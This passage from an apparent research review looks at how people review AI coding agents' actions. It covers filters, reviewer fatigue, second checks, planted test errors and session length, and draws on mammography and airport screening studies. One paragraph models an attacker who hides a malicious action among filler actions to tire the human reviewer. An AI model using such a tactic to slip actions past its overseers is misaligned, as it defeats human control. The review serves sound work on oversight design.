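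A filter also normally learns only from the cases it sends to people, so it gets no feedback on its mistakes about the rest. Lykouris and Weng reserve a place in the queue for one post at a time, chosen because its label would help the system learn. A filter for agent actions could learn in the same way if people reviewed selected actions it had not flagged.

### Filters calibrated to a tiring reviewer

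*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who tires with each escalation. The reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until reliability falls to 20%. A filter gives each of 125 coding actions a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those above a threshold.

| Reviews before fatigue starts | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the filter escalates everything |
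|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse than escalating about two-thirds in each case, because routine items tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. This result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which nobody fitted to real people. The best percentages also would not apply to an ordinary queue, because 83 of the 125 test actions called for approval or blocking. If only 0.2% of actions were harmful, as in the example of 5,000 actions, the best share to escalate would probably be far smaller.

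An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a cautious filter that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 filler actions. A filter that escalated 26% kept the reviewer fresh until the attacker had sent about 100. After that, its protection also weakened, so escalating less often forces the attacker to send more filler but doesn't prevent the attack.

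The filter also has to reflect somebody's idea of risk. The three reviewers who labeled these actions, with an agreement of κ = 0.52, were personas played by a language model. The cautious persona called 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87, so 64% of actions would need approval or blocking under the first set of labels and 30% under the second. If human reviewers differ as much, a team's attitude to risk could affect the workload more than the technical quality of its filter does.

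Other systems adjust to fatigue as it develops. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts who improve during a short warm-up and then get worse as they handle more cases. The system counts the cases each expert has handled and keeps the total within a set limit. It sends a hard case to a fresh expert but may leave an equally hard one to the AI when the expert is tired. The method was more accurate than earlier ones for the same amount of human work.

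A fixed curve will not suit everyone, because people tire at different rates and recover after a break. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) instead estimates an expert's current reliability from the accuracy of their recent answers. This method outperformed standard ones in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated experts. Some simulations copied the changing accuracy of real people who had labelled photographs.

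To apply this to agents, the designer would need to know whether the reviewer's recent decisions were correct, which could be checked by planting errors. The designer must also decide what happens to an action when the reviewer is too tired to judge it. In these experiments, the AI decides such cases. Holding an irreversible action for another reviewer, or blocking it, would be safer than letting it run.

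### What a second check adds

A company might also have both a person and an automated check review every action. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands gives an idea of the benefit, because human reviewers and an automated check judged the same 1,053 commands.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
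| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If an objection from either the testers or the automated check were enough to stop a command, the two together would stop 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They should have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so commands that were hard for the check were apparently hard for people too.

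The pair would have done much worse if a command were stopped only when the automatic check flagged it and the person also rejected it. They would have stopped just 137 commands, or 13%. A design that lets people overrule every automatic block could come close to this if they overrule blocks as readily as the testers approved prompts. The testers saw no warnings from the check, though, and a warning would probably make people more careful.

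A reviewer might add more by looking for particular faults that the check cannot detect. For instance, having a person review edits inside the project would have covered the gap that Ji and colleagues found in an earlier version.

Breast screening has a longer record of second checks. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms for which the second radiologist did not know the first one's decision. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82, or 13% more, and called back 612 more women for tests. Each extra cancer therefore took about 1,200 second readings and six to seven false alarms. In an English study reported by Diagnostic Imaging, second readers alone found 627 of 7,055 cancers, or 9%. The invasive cancers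 among them tended to be smaller, so the second check contributed less to finding the most advanced disease.

A second radiologist's reading added far more than the testers added to Anthropic's check, even though both radiologists had similar training. One likely reason is that screening is the radiologists' whole job, while the testers were trying to write code. The automated check had also left few commands for the testers to find.

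A second reader's judgment is less independent if they know what the first decided. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed 1,119,191 screenings in England. When the first reader wanted to call back a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. Seeing that the first reader had found nothing did not change how often the second disagreed. Hiding the decision did not clearly affect the number of cancers found, though practices differed between screening centres, and other differences between the centres may have affected the comparison.

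### Using AI to decide who gets a second reading

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the Swedish MASAI trial, which tested whether AI could be used to reserve a second radiologist's reading for the women most likely to need it. An AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. In earlier studies, the top tenth had contained 87–90% of the cancers found at screening.

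Among the first 80,033 women, the AI-supported group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome for all 105,934 women, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that the new procedure was not substantially worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of healthy women in both groups received a correct all-clear.

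Fewer readings therefore coincided with a higher catch rate and no more false alarms. The improvement cannot be attributed to the allocation of readings alone, because radiologists also saw the risk scores, saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas in images that scored 8 or more, and were told to call back nearly everyone in the riskiest 1%. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

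In MASAI's normal procedure, at least one person read every woman's mammogram. The trial thus supports using an automated score to decide which agent actions get a second reviewer, but it did not test skipping human review for low-scoring cases. The agent filter in the example of 5,000 actions skips review for unflagged actions, so the team needs its own evidence that those actions are safe.

That evidence can become outdated. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports tests of a Google system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the AI flagged 25% of the interval cancers that the original screening had missed, and a simulation in which it replaced the second reader cut reading time by 32%. Researchers then ran it at 12 working sites without letting it affect patients, and had to reset its threshold because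 the images differed from the earlier ones. An agent filter could need the same adjustment whenever the company adds a tool or changes the model behind its agents.

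## Rare errors, feedback and planted test items

Even with a good filter, most actions in a reviewer's queue are harmless. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Many attempts to remove it have failed. One of the more promising remedies is to plant known errors among the real items, so that people come to expect errors.

### Why people miss rare targets

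In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked untrained volunteers to look for tools in images resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. They also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016). If their ability to tell images with tools from images without them stayed the same, a rise in misses from 7% to 30% would accompany a fall in false alarms from, say, 10% to 1.3%.

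Two changes in behaviour seem to be responsible. People demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments that recorded where people looked. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects, took longer to reach the target, and were less likely to recognise it when they looked at it. A reviewer of agent actions could likewise stop reading halfway through a long command, or read all of it and dismiss an unfamiliar web address as probably harmless.

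Experts also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an urban hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

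Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because a test session differs from clinical work in other ways. But Wolfe reports similar effects among newly trained airport screeners and cytologists, who examine cells for signs of disease. He suggests rarity could cause about half of the errors in breast screening.

Detection depends on how often each kind of target appears, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees risky deletions might still miss a rare leak of customer data.

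In a July 2026 meta-analysis, Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when targets were rare (in 1–30% of displays) with their performance when targets were common (in 40–60%). People's threshold for reporting a target was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell displays with a target from those without was 0.13 standard deviations lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The threshold shifted more when the gap in prevalence was larger, and it shifted about as much for professionals as for novices.

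The true shift may be smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data. Few studies tested a prevalence below 1%, so they provide little evidence about an unfiltered queue in which 0.2% of actions are harmful. Still, the direction of the shift is well established, so reviewers may miss dangerous commands that they are able to recognise.

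### How feedback changes the effect

Rarity can also make people object more readily. In 2018 Levari and colleagues showed people coloured dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed experiments were unethical. This widening of a category as examples of it become rare is called prevalence-induced concept change.

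*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that the direction in which people's judgments shift when a category becomes rare depends on feedback. The 51 people analysed each judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without it. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots. People then became less likely to call a given dot blue when they had feedback, and more likely when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart barely changed.

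Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they answer "no" and suspect they have become too strict about what counts as blue. People with feedback learn that targets are rare and that more of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they answer "blue" less often.

The pattern is similar when people search for a target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to find the letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who received feedback missed more Ts when Ts were rare. The 98 who received no feedback did not reliably miss more, but they raised more false alarms. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, feedback after every trial made the rise in the threshold about one standard deviation larger. Feedback after a block of trials made no detectable difference,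 though all six of those estimates came from one publication.

People can show the low-prevalence effect without feedback if they already know that targets are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* gives this as the probable reason medical experts miss rare cases in the clinic, where they get no immediate feedback.

Experienced users of coding agents are in a similar position. They seldom learn whether a particular approval was correct, but they know that most commands are harmless, so they will probably object too rarely. A new reviewer told only to stop "anything suspicious" might drift the other way. As agents improve and serious errors become rarer, this reviewer could start refusing actions they would once have approved. Examples of what to stop might not prevent the drift, since they did not alter the shift in Lyu's experiments. Regular feedback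 on cases with an agreed answer would be a better safeguard.

### Delays, split displays and second searchers

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite an experiment in which making people wait before they answered failed to eliminate the effect. A delay can still prevent accidental keypresses. Fleck (2007) showed that people often know a target was present but press the wrong key in haste, and can catch the mistake if they are allowed to correct it. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that delays and corrections work in simple searches but not in difficult ones. By analogy, a few seconds in which to cancel an approval would help a reviewer who clicked too fast, but not one who misjudged the command.

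Dividing the material doesn't help much either. In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (2010), Kunar, Rich and Wolfe split the objects into two groups, separated in space or time, but people still missed rare targets. Becker and colleagues also describe failed attempts to make searches more thorough by showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Splitting a long script across two approval screens might therefore achieve little.

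Another approach is to ask people to pick the object that most resembles the target. When researchers tried this, the low-prevalence effect disappeared, but people had to pick something in every image. The effect returned when other researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the chosen object was a target. Asking a reviewer to name the riskiest action in a batch could have the same weakness, because the reviewer would still have to decide whether to stop it.

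Adding a second searcher has produced mixed results. In one of Wolfe's experiments, people working in pairs tended to miss the same targets. *Errors in visual search* found that misses were almost entirely random when targets were clearly visible, but that people consistently missed some faint targets. If two people each missed 30% of targets independently, together they would miss only 9%, but if they missed the same ones, the second person would find no additional targets.

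Double reading finds more cancers in breast screening, but cancer is rare in the second reader's queue too, so the cause of the low-prevalence effect remains.

### Bursts of frequent targets

Wolfe and his colleagues had more success when they changed how often people saw a target. In a 2007 experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people searched 1,000 luggage images without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers interrupted this work with ten bursts of 40 images. Half the images in each burst contained a target, and people received feedback during the bursts. Their miss rate was then no higher for rare targets than for frequent ones.

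However, the bursts added 400 images to the 1,000 real ones. People also raised more false alarms, so their discrimination stayed about the same. In later experiments with cytologists and airport screeners, bursts improved discrimination as well. The effect of a burst fades within a few dozen trials, so a single training session at the start of the day would probably not be enough.

The frequent targets also have to be relevant. In another of Wolfe's experiments, people found a rare tool more often when a different tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

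### Scattered planted errors

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets work when they are scattered through the task instead of grouped in bursts. In all four experiments, students looked for letters among similar shapes, and the researchers calculated catch rates from the real trials only.

In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L-like shapes. They completed 250 real trials, 10% of which contained a T, both with and without 50 extra trials. For about half the students, the extra trials came in one burst, and half of them contained a T. For the rest, the extra trials were scattered and all contained a T. Both arrangements raised the catch rate on real trials by about the same amount. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, but students took about 8% longer to decide that a real trial contained no T.

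The second experiment showed that the benefit can be limited to the kind of target that is planted. In it, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, while the researchers varied the share of planted targets that were each letter. The larger a letter's share, the more its catch rate rose. When all the planted targets were Ts, students became better at finding real Ts but no better at finding real Os.

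The third experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 32 people, helps explain this. Planted targets raised the catch rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. People looked first at objects that resembled the more frequently planted letter, but they did not look at more objects before giving up. When a display contained a target, they failed to look at it 12.5% of the time, down from 17.8%.

In the fourth experiment, 81 people saw one letter in 80% of the planted trials and another in 20%, and only some of them received feedback on those trials. The catch rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the frequently planted letter. The rise for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could have been chance. Planted targets helped even without feedback, so Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because without it people miss about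 30% of the planted targets and learn nothing from those misses.

This recommendation need not conflict with the finding that feedback worsens the low-prevalence effect. Feedback on every real item repeatedly confirms that nothing was there, whereas feedback on planted items shows people only targets.

Catch rates rose without extra false alarms, which suggests that discrimination improved, but false alarms were too rare for the researchers to calculate d′. The letters were also far simpler than anything a professional searches for. Becker and colleagues suggest that planting a variety of weapons might make people better at finding weapons in general, but they did not test this.

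### Threat Image Projection at airports

Airports already plant test items on a large scale. A system called Threat Image Projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener detects it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictitious. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which the system inserted threats into the images of 4% of bags. Many airports follow a European Union regulation that requires screeners who detect too few of these threats to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

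Planted threats seem to help screeners detect real ones. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted a system for planting threats, compared with airports that had not, and screeners said the system made their work more engaging. But the United States classifies the system's performance data, so it is hard to judge how well it works or which settings work best.

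The fictitious threats do not always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 such images. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it placed the threat in a bag.

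Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the planted threats. They may do worse with real ones, since some of the planted images had flaws that made them recognizable as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that screeners could start looking for these flaws instead of the weapons.

### Catch trials compared with double screening

Chen and Howe tested planted targets as a substitute for a second reader in breast screening. In the usual procedure, two people examined every image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, only one person examined each image at first, which freed capacity for catch trials, extra images that always contained a target and came with feedback. These raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, which takes about 71 planted images for every 100 real ones. Participants knew about the catch trials and their purpose.

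The first experiment used letters that were easy to tell from the background. Participants probably caught more targets with catch trials than with double screening, and there was weak evidence of better discrimination. The second used blurred discs that resembled tumours. Participants probably caught more of these with catch trials too, but false alarms almost tripled to about 20% and discrimination was no better. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

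Each experiment had only 14 initial observers, none with medical training. The comparison was also demanding, because catch trials had to outperform a second person. Planted targets could therefore still help a single reviewer who would otherwise work without them. The results do suggest that planted errors will cause more false alarms when good and bad items are hard to tell apart. In agent review, that would favour using them for blatantly dangerous commands that people overlook, more than for actions whose acceptability is debatable.

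### Planting errors in a queue of agent actions

Applying these findings to agent review is an inference, because participants in most of the experiments looked for objects in pictures, whereas a reviewer reads commands and works out what they would do. Greater suspicion might not have helped the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, who were already checking the code but in the wrong ways. Planted errors are more likely to help when anyone who reads the approval prompt closely can see the danger.

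The number of planted errors depends on how common the reviewer should expect harmful actions to be. The table assumes 5,000 actions a day, with two minutes to review each flagged action and 30 seconds to review each action in the unfiltered queue.

| Share of bad items, including planted ones | Planted errors among 109 flagged actions | Extra review time | Planted errors among all 5,000 actions | Extra review time |
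|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 4 minutes | 544 | 4.5 hours |
| 25% | 24 | 48 minutes | 1,653 | 13.8 hours |
| 50% | 91 | 3 hours | 4,980 | 41.5 hours |

A share of 25% matches Becker's first experiment with scattered targets. If it raised a reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 68%, roughly the gain for the frequently planted letter in the fourth experiment, the reviewer would stop another 0.7 of the nine harmful actions in the filtered queue each day. If each takes 600 minutes to fix, as in the earlier example, that would save about 430 minutes. Reviewing the planted errors would take 48 minutes. If false alarms also rose from 6% to 18%, the reviewer would stop 12 more acceptable actions, which would take 10 minutes each, or two hours in total.

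On these assumptions, planting errors would be worthwhile in the filtered queue. In the unfiltered queue, the same improvement would save 480 minutes but require 826 minutes of extra review, before counting false alarms. The size of the gain is the weakest assumption, because it comes from students looking for letters. A team could start with a few planted errors a day and add more only if reviewers caught more real errors.

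The planted errors should cover the kinds of harm that the team most wants to stop. If they are all mass deletions, reviewers may get better at noticing deletions but not emails to the wrong customer. Past incidents and near misses are a good source, as long as the team varies the details so that reviewers don't memorise particular commands. Each error also has to suit the agent's task. For example, it would be implausible for an agent adjusting the colours of a web page to suddenly propose uploading the company's passwords.

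As soon as reviewers approve or reject a planted item, the software should tell them it was planted and show them which part was dangerous. It should not congratulate them after every ordinary approval, because that would keep reminding them how rare harmful actions are. It must also prevent planted commands from running. If the planted text temporarily replaces a real request, as in Anthropic's experiment, the software must then show the reviewer the real one, or the agent could carry out an action that nobody has reviewed.

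Planted errors suit dedicated reviewers better than people using an agent for their own work. An employer can set aside 48 minutes a day for a reviewer to handle test items. A developer who already finds prompts disruptive would have more reason to turn them off if some were fake.

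## Choosing batch size and length of session

A dedicated reviewer has 133 items to get through each day, made up of 109 flagged actions and 24 planted errors, which takes almost four and a half hours. "Batching" that work can mean four things. The reviewer might read all 133 items in one run or take a break every half hour. They might decide each item separately or approve ten with one click. An item might be a single command or a whole finished task. Items might interrupt other work as they arrive or be held until a scheduled time. Evidence about one of these choices often doesn't apply to the others.

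### How long people can review without a break

During the Second World War, British radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Mackworth then asked observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They too did worse after half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it led regulators to limit how long airport screeners may look at X-ray images before a break. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found only four earlier studies of the decrement in real working conditions, among hundreds of publications on it.

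The largest test of a remedy was CO-OPS, a randomised trial in 46 English breast screening centres. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues reported its results in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (2016). In the trial, 360 qualified readers examined mammograms from 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches, typically of 35 women each. Two people read every batch, and software randomly assigned the second reader either the same order as the first or the reverse. If readers grew less alert towards the end of a batch, reversing the order would give each woman's images at least one fairly fresh reader.

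Reversing the order made no difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read the batch in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read it in the same order, and they disagreed with each other equally often. A single reader's cancer detection rate did not change over 40 cases, but the share of women the reader wanted to call back for tests fell from 6.4% at the first case to 4.6% at the fortieth.

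A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for performance to decline, but readers often worked through several batches in a row. For the 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues joined these into longer runs that ended when a reader had entered no decision for 20 minutes. After adjustment for the women's age and screening history, the share of women called back fell from 4.66% at the start of a run to 3.69% at the 100th woman and 3.24% at the 200th. The average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The researchers detected no loss of sensitivity (the share of cancers caught), even though 200 cases take most readers about two hours.

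This part of the work is observational, because nobody assigned readers to long or short runs. But the call-back rate also fell among people reading the same batches in opposite orders, so the cause was not that the more suspicious images came first. It fell in runs of every length, which rules out stricter readers working for longer as the explanation.

A less reassuring Norwegian study found that radiologists' sensitivity fell over long runs of readings. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists, treating a break of at least 15 minutes as the end of a run. Their model estimated sensitivity at 88.6% for the tenth reading in a run, 87.7% for the 60th and 85.9% for the 150th. The false alarm rate among healthy women also fell, from 5.2% at the tenth reading to 4.1% at the 150th.

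### Why the English and Norwegian results differ

A change in the decision threshold could explain much of both results. Applying the formulas for d′ and c to the Norwegian rates gives a d′ of 2.83 at the tenth position and 2.81 at the 150th, while c rises from 0.21 to 0.33. The radiologists could tell cancer from healthy tissue about as well at the 150th position as at the tenth, but they needed more evidence before flagging a case. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the change in the English data to a higher threshold and a shorter search of each image.

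They suggest that English readers start with such a low threshold that the first women they stop calling back have only minimal signs of disease, so few cancers are missed. In Norway, the same shift may exclude more women who have cancer. This is plausible but hard to confirm. Radiologists in the two countries flagged broadly similar shares of women, and the cancers may differ because England screens women every three years and Norway every two.

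The two studies also define a miss differently. The English researchers counted any cancer diagnosed within three years of screening. Some of those cancers would have been invisible at the time, and these unavoidable misses make it harder to detect a change in the avoidable ones. The Norwegian researchers counted a miss only if the other radiologist had flagged the woman and tests then found cancer, so their figures leave out cancers that both radiologists overlooked. Since both usually read in the same order, they may have missed more of the same cancers late in a run, and the true decline could be steeper than the published one. On the other hand, staff sometimes moved women with suspicious findings to the front of the queue, which would make early readings look unusually successful. Backmann and colleagues excluded the first three positions for this reason, but that may not have removed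 the whole effect.

The disagreement is also smaller than the conclusions imply. In England, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further women (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Between the tenth and the 150th woman, that compounds to about 5% fewer detections, with a plausible range from 16% fewer to 2% more. In Norway, detections fell from 4.0 to 3.7 per 1,000 readings over the same span, or about 7.5%. The English result is therefore compatible with a small loss like Norway's.

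Whether such a loss matters depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Between those two positions in Norway, radiologists raised about 11 fewer false alarms per 1,000 readings and found 0.3 fewer cancers, or roughly 37 false alarms avoided for each additional missed cancer. Backmann and colleagues tentatively suggest runs of 60 to 70. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues would let readers choose to examine several sessions of up to 200 women in succession.

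### Why approvers of agent commands may decline faster

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. In standard deviation units, that drop is about five times the one among Norwegian mammogram readers. If most of it is a real decline and not a difference between testers, something about reading mammograms must protect readers from a decline that large.

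One candidate is control over pace. A radar signal disappears if the operator looks away, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it. An approval prompt also stays, so agent users have this advantage too, at least in principle. But they don't control when the next prompt arrives, and the agent does nothing until they answer. Self-pacing may also stop helping when there is too much work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport screeners whose performance declined over time only when the flow of bags was heavy.

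Training and audit are larger differences. Mammogram readers in England must hold a qualification and read at least 5,000 cases a year. They take an annual test and compare their results with their peers' results. Each month, every centre also reviews the cancers that appeared between screenings. A developer who approves commands usually has none of this. Nor is review the developer's main task, as it is for mammogram readers.

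No study has tested which of these protections matters most. Code reviewers offer a partial clue, because they are skilled, set their own pace and treat review as a recognised part of the job. Yu and colleagues followed reviewers of agent-written code and found that their approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Unless the agents' code had improved, this suggests that skill and self-pacing are not enough without audits that regularly uncover mistakes.

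An employer can give agent reviewers most of the working conditions that mammogram readers have. Wu and colleagues recommend that managers count supervising agents as work and leave time for it, because most of the developers they surveyed found it demanding even when their overall workload had fallen. They also hypothesize that people review less closely as requests accumulate in a session, but they leave this to future research, so a company should measure whether this happens among its own staff before designing a schedule around it.

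### Breaks, shifts and rotation

Breaks affect a reviewer's threshold for flagging a case as well as their energy. In the pilot study for CO-OPS, seven readers called back more women in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*). In the later analysis, longer breaks had a stronger effect. Readers' initial call-back rate was 5.0% after at least eight hours away and 4.7% across all breaks of 20 minutes or more.

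In mammography, this renewed suspicion mostly produces extra false alarms, which is why Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour long, uninterrupted sessions. Agent reviewers may instead miss dangerous commands because they have become too reluctant to object. If so, a break that makes them more willing to object could be worth some extra false alarms. This is an inference from medical data, and nobody seems to have tested it on approval prompts.

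In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend enforced breaks, shifts that divide long or high-stakes oversight among several people, and rotation between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. Reviewers who miss planted errors could be given a break, rotated or retrained. The authors also propose separating roles so that the person who approves an action does not benefit from it. These proposals draw on research into automation and fatigue, but this is a position paper and does not test them.

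The case for requiring breaks is weaker than the case for offering them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an airport where screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes and stop when they chose detected the same share of planted threats as screeners who worked for 20 minutes at a time, and felt more engaged. But *Looks Fine to Me* found that people are poor judges of their own reviewing. A sensible compromise is to let reviewers choose their breaks until they miss more planted errors than usual, and then require a break.

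Unlike a break, rotating reviewers in the middle of a related series of actions could hide a problem, because a new reviewer has to learn what the agent is doing before they can recognise a departure from its task. Handing over between tasks is safer. Rotation also won't remove the low-prevalence effect, because the replacement will soon learn that most of the queue is harmless.

### How large one item should be

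Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at once. The usual source for this limit is a ten-month study at Cisco that ended in 2006, in which 50 developers performed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that developers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines once a review exceeded 200 lines, and recommends 200 lines as a good limit and 400 as the maximum.

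The study came from Smart Bear, which sold the review software Cisco was using, as founder Jason Cohen confirmed in an interview with Dr. Dobb's. This commercial interest does not make the result wrong, but the method has more serious weaknesses. The critique *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* (mikeconley.ca, 2009) notes that the defect counts came from a random sample of 300 reviews, 61% of which found no defects. The study had no control group, and developers found defects at a roughly constant rate per hour whatever the size of the review.

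That constant rate could explain why reviewers found fewer defects per line in longer changes. Suppose a developer finds 15 defects an hour and spends an hour on every review. They will find 75 defects per 1,000 lines in a 200-line change, but only 37.5 in a 400-line change. If both changes had the same density of defects, the developer missed a larger share of them in the longer one because they spent half as much time on each line. Splitting the longer change into two reviews would help only if the developer then spent two hours on it. Longer changes may also contain fewer defects per line, for example when a programmer renames something in hundreds of places. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because it counted only the defects that reviewers found, not the total number.

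The recommended time limit is supported by even less evidence. AgileConnection derives a maximum of one hour by dividing 400 lines by a top speed of 400 lines an hour, although it adds that other research supports a limit of 60 to 90 minutes. Later accounts made the findings sound more exact. Bitpipe's *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review* credits Cisco's study with showing that reviewers who stay within the limits find 70–90% of defects, but calculating that percentage would require knowing the total number of defects.

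Other evidence supports smaller changes but no particular size. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that there is very little quantitative guidance on size. It cites Google's rule of thumb that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large, and a 2019 study by Baum and colleagues that found reviews were more effective on smaller changes. However, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, found that changes to about ten files had the lowest rate of later bugs, with higher rates for both very small and very large changes.

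In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) asked 28 developers and students to review the same changes to a small game. Half of them received all the changes in one proposal, and the others received two proposals, each with a single purpose. People who reviewed the divided version raised fewer false alarms but found no more of the actual defects. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in defect detection. It suggests that dividing work by purpose is worthwhile mainly because it reduces false alarms.

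For agents, the number of lines on the screen can be a very poor measure of size, because a one-line command may run a long script. Dividing an agent's work too finely can hide harm that arises only from a combination of steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi therefore suggest letting the agent complete a logical unit of work and showing all its changes together. This suits reversible edits. If a step is irreversible, the agent has to stop before taking it, and the reviewer should see that step along with the ones that led to it.

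### Interrupting people or waiting for a set time

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) illustrates the usual arrangement with a request to reorganise a program's login code. The agent may ask for approval dozens of times, once for each file it writes and each command it runs, and each time the developer has to leave their own work and return to it.

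Mammography again provides the nearest comparison. Clinics can read each woman's images as she attends, between other duties, or collect them for an uninterrupted session. Two studies from 2005 that Backmann and colleagues cite found that uninterrupted batch reading reduced the number of women called back without affecting the number of cancers found. CO-OPS later measured a fall in call-backs over a run, which may be part of the reason. So the evidence shows that grouping reviews prevents false alarms and saves time, but not that it helps people catch more. There still appears to be no comparable experiment with agent requests.

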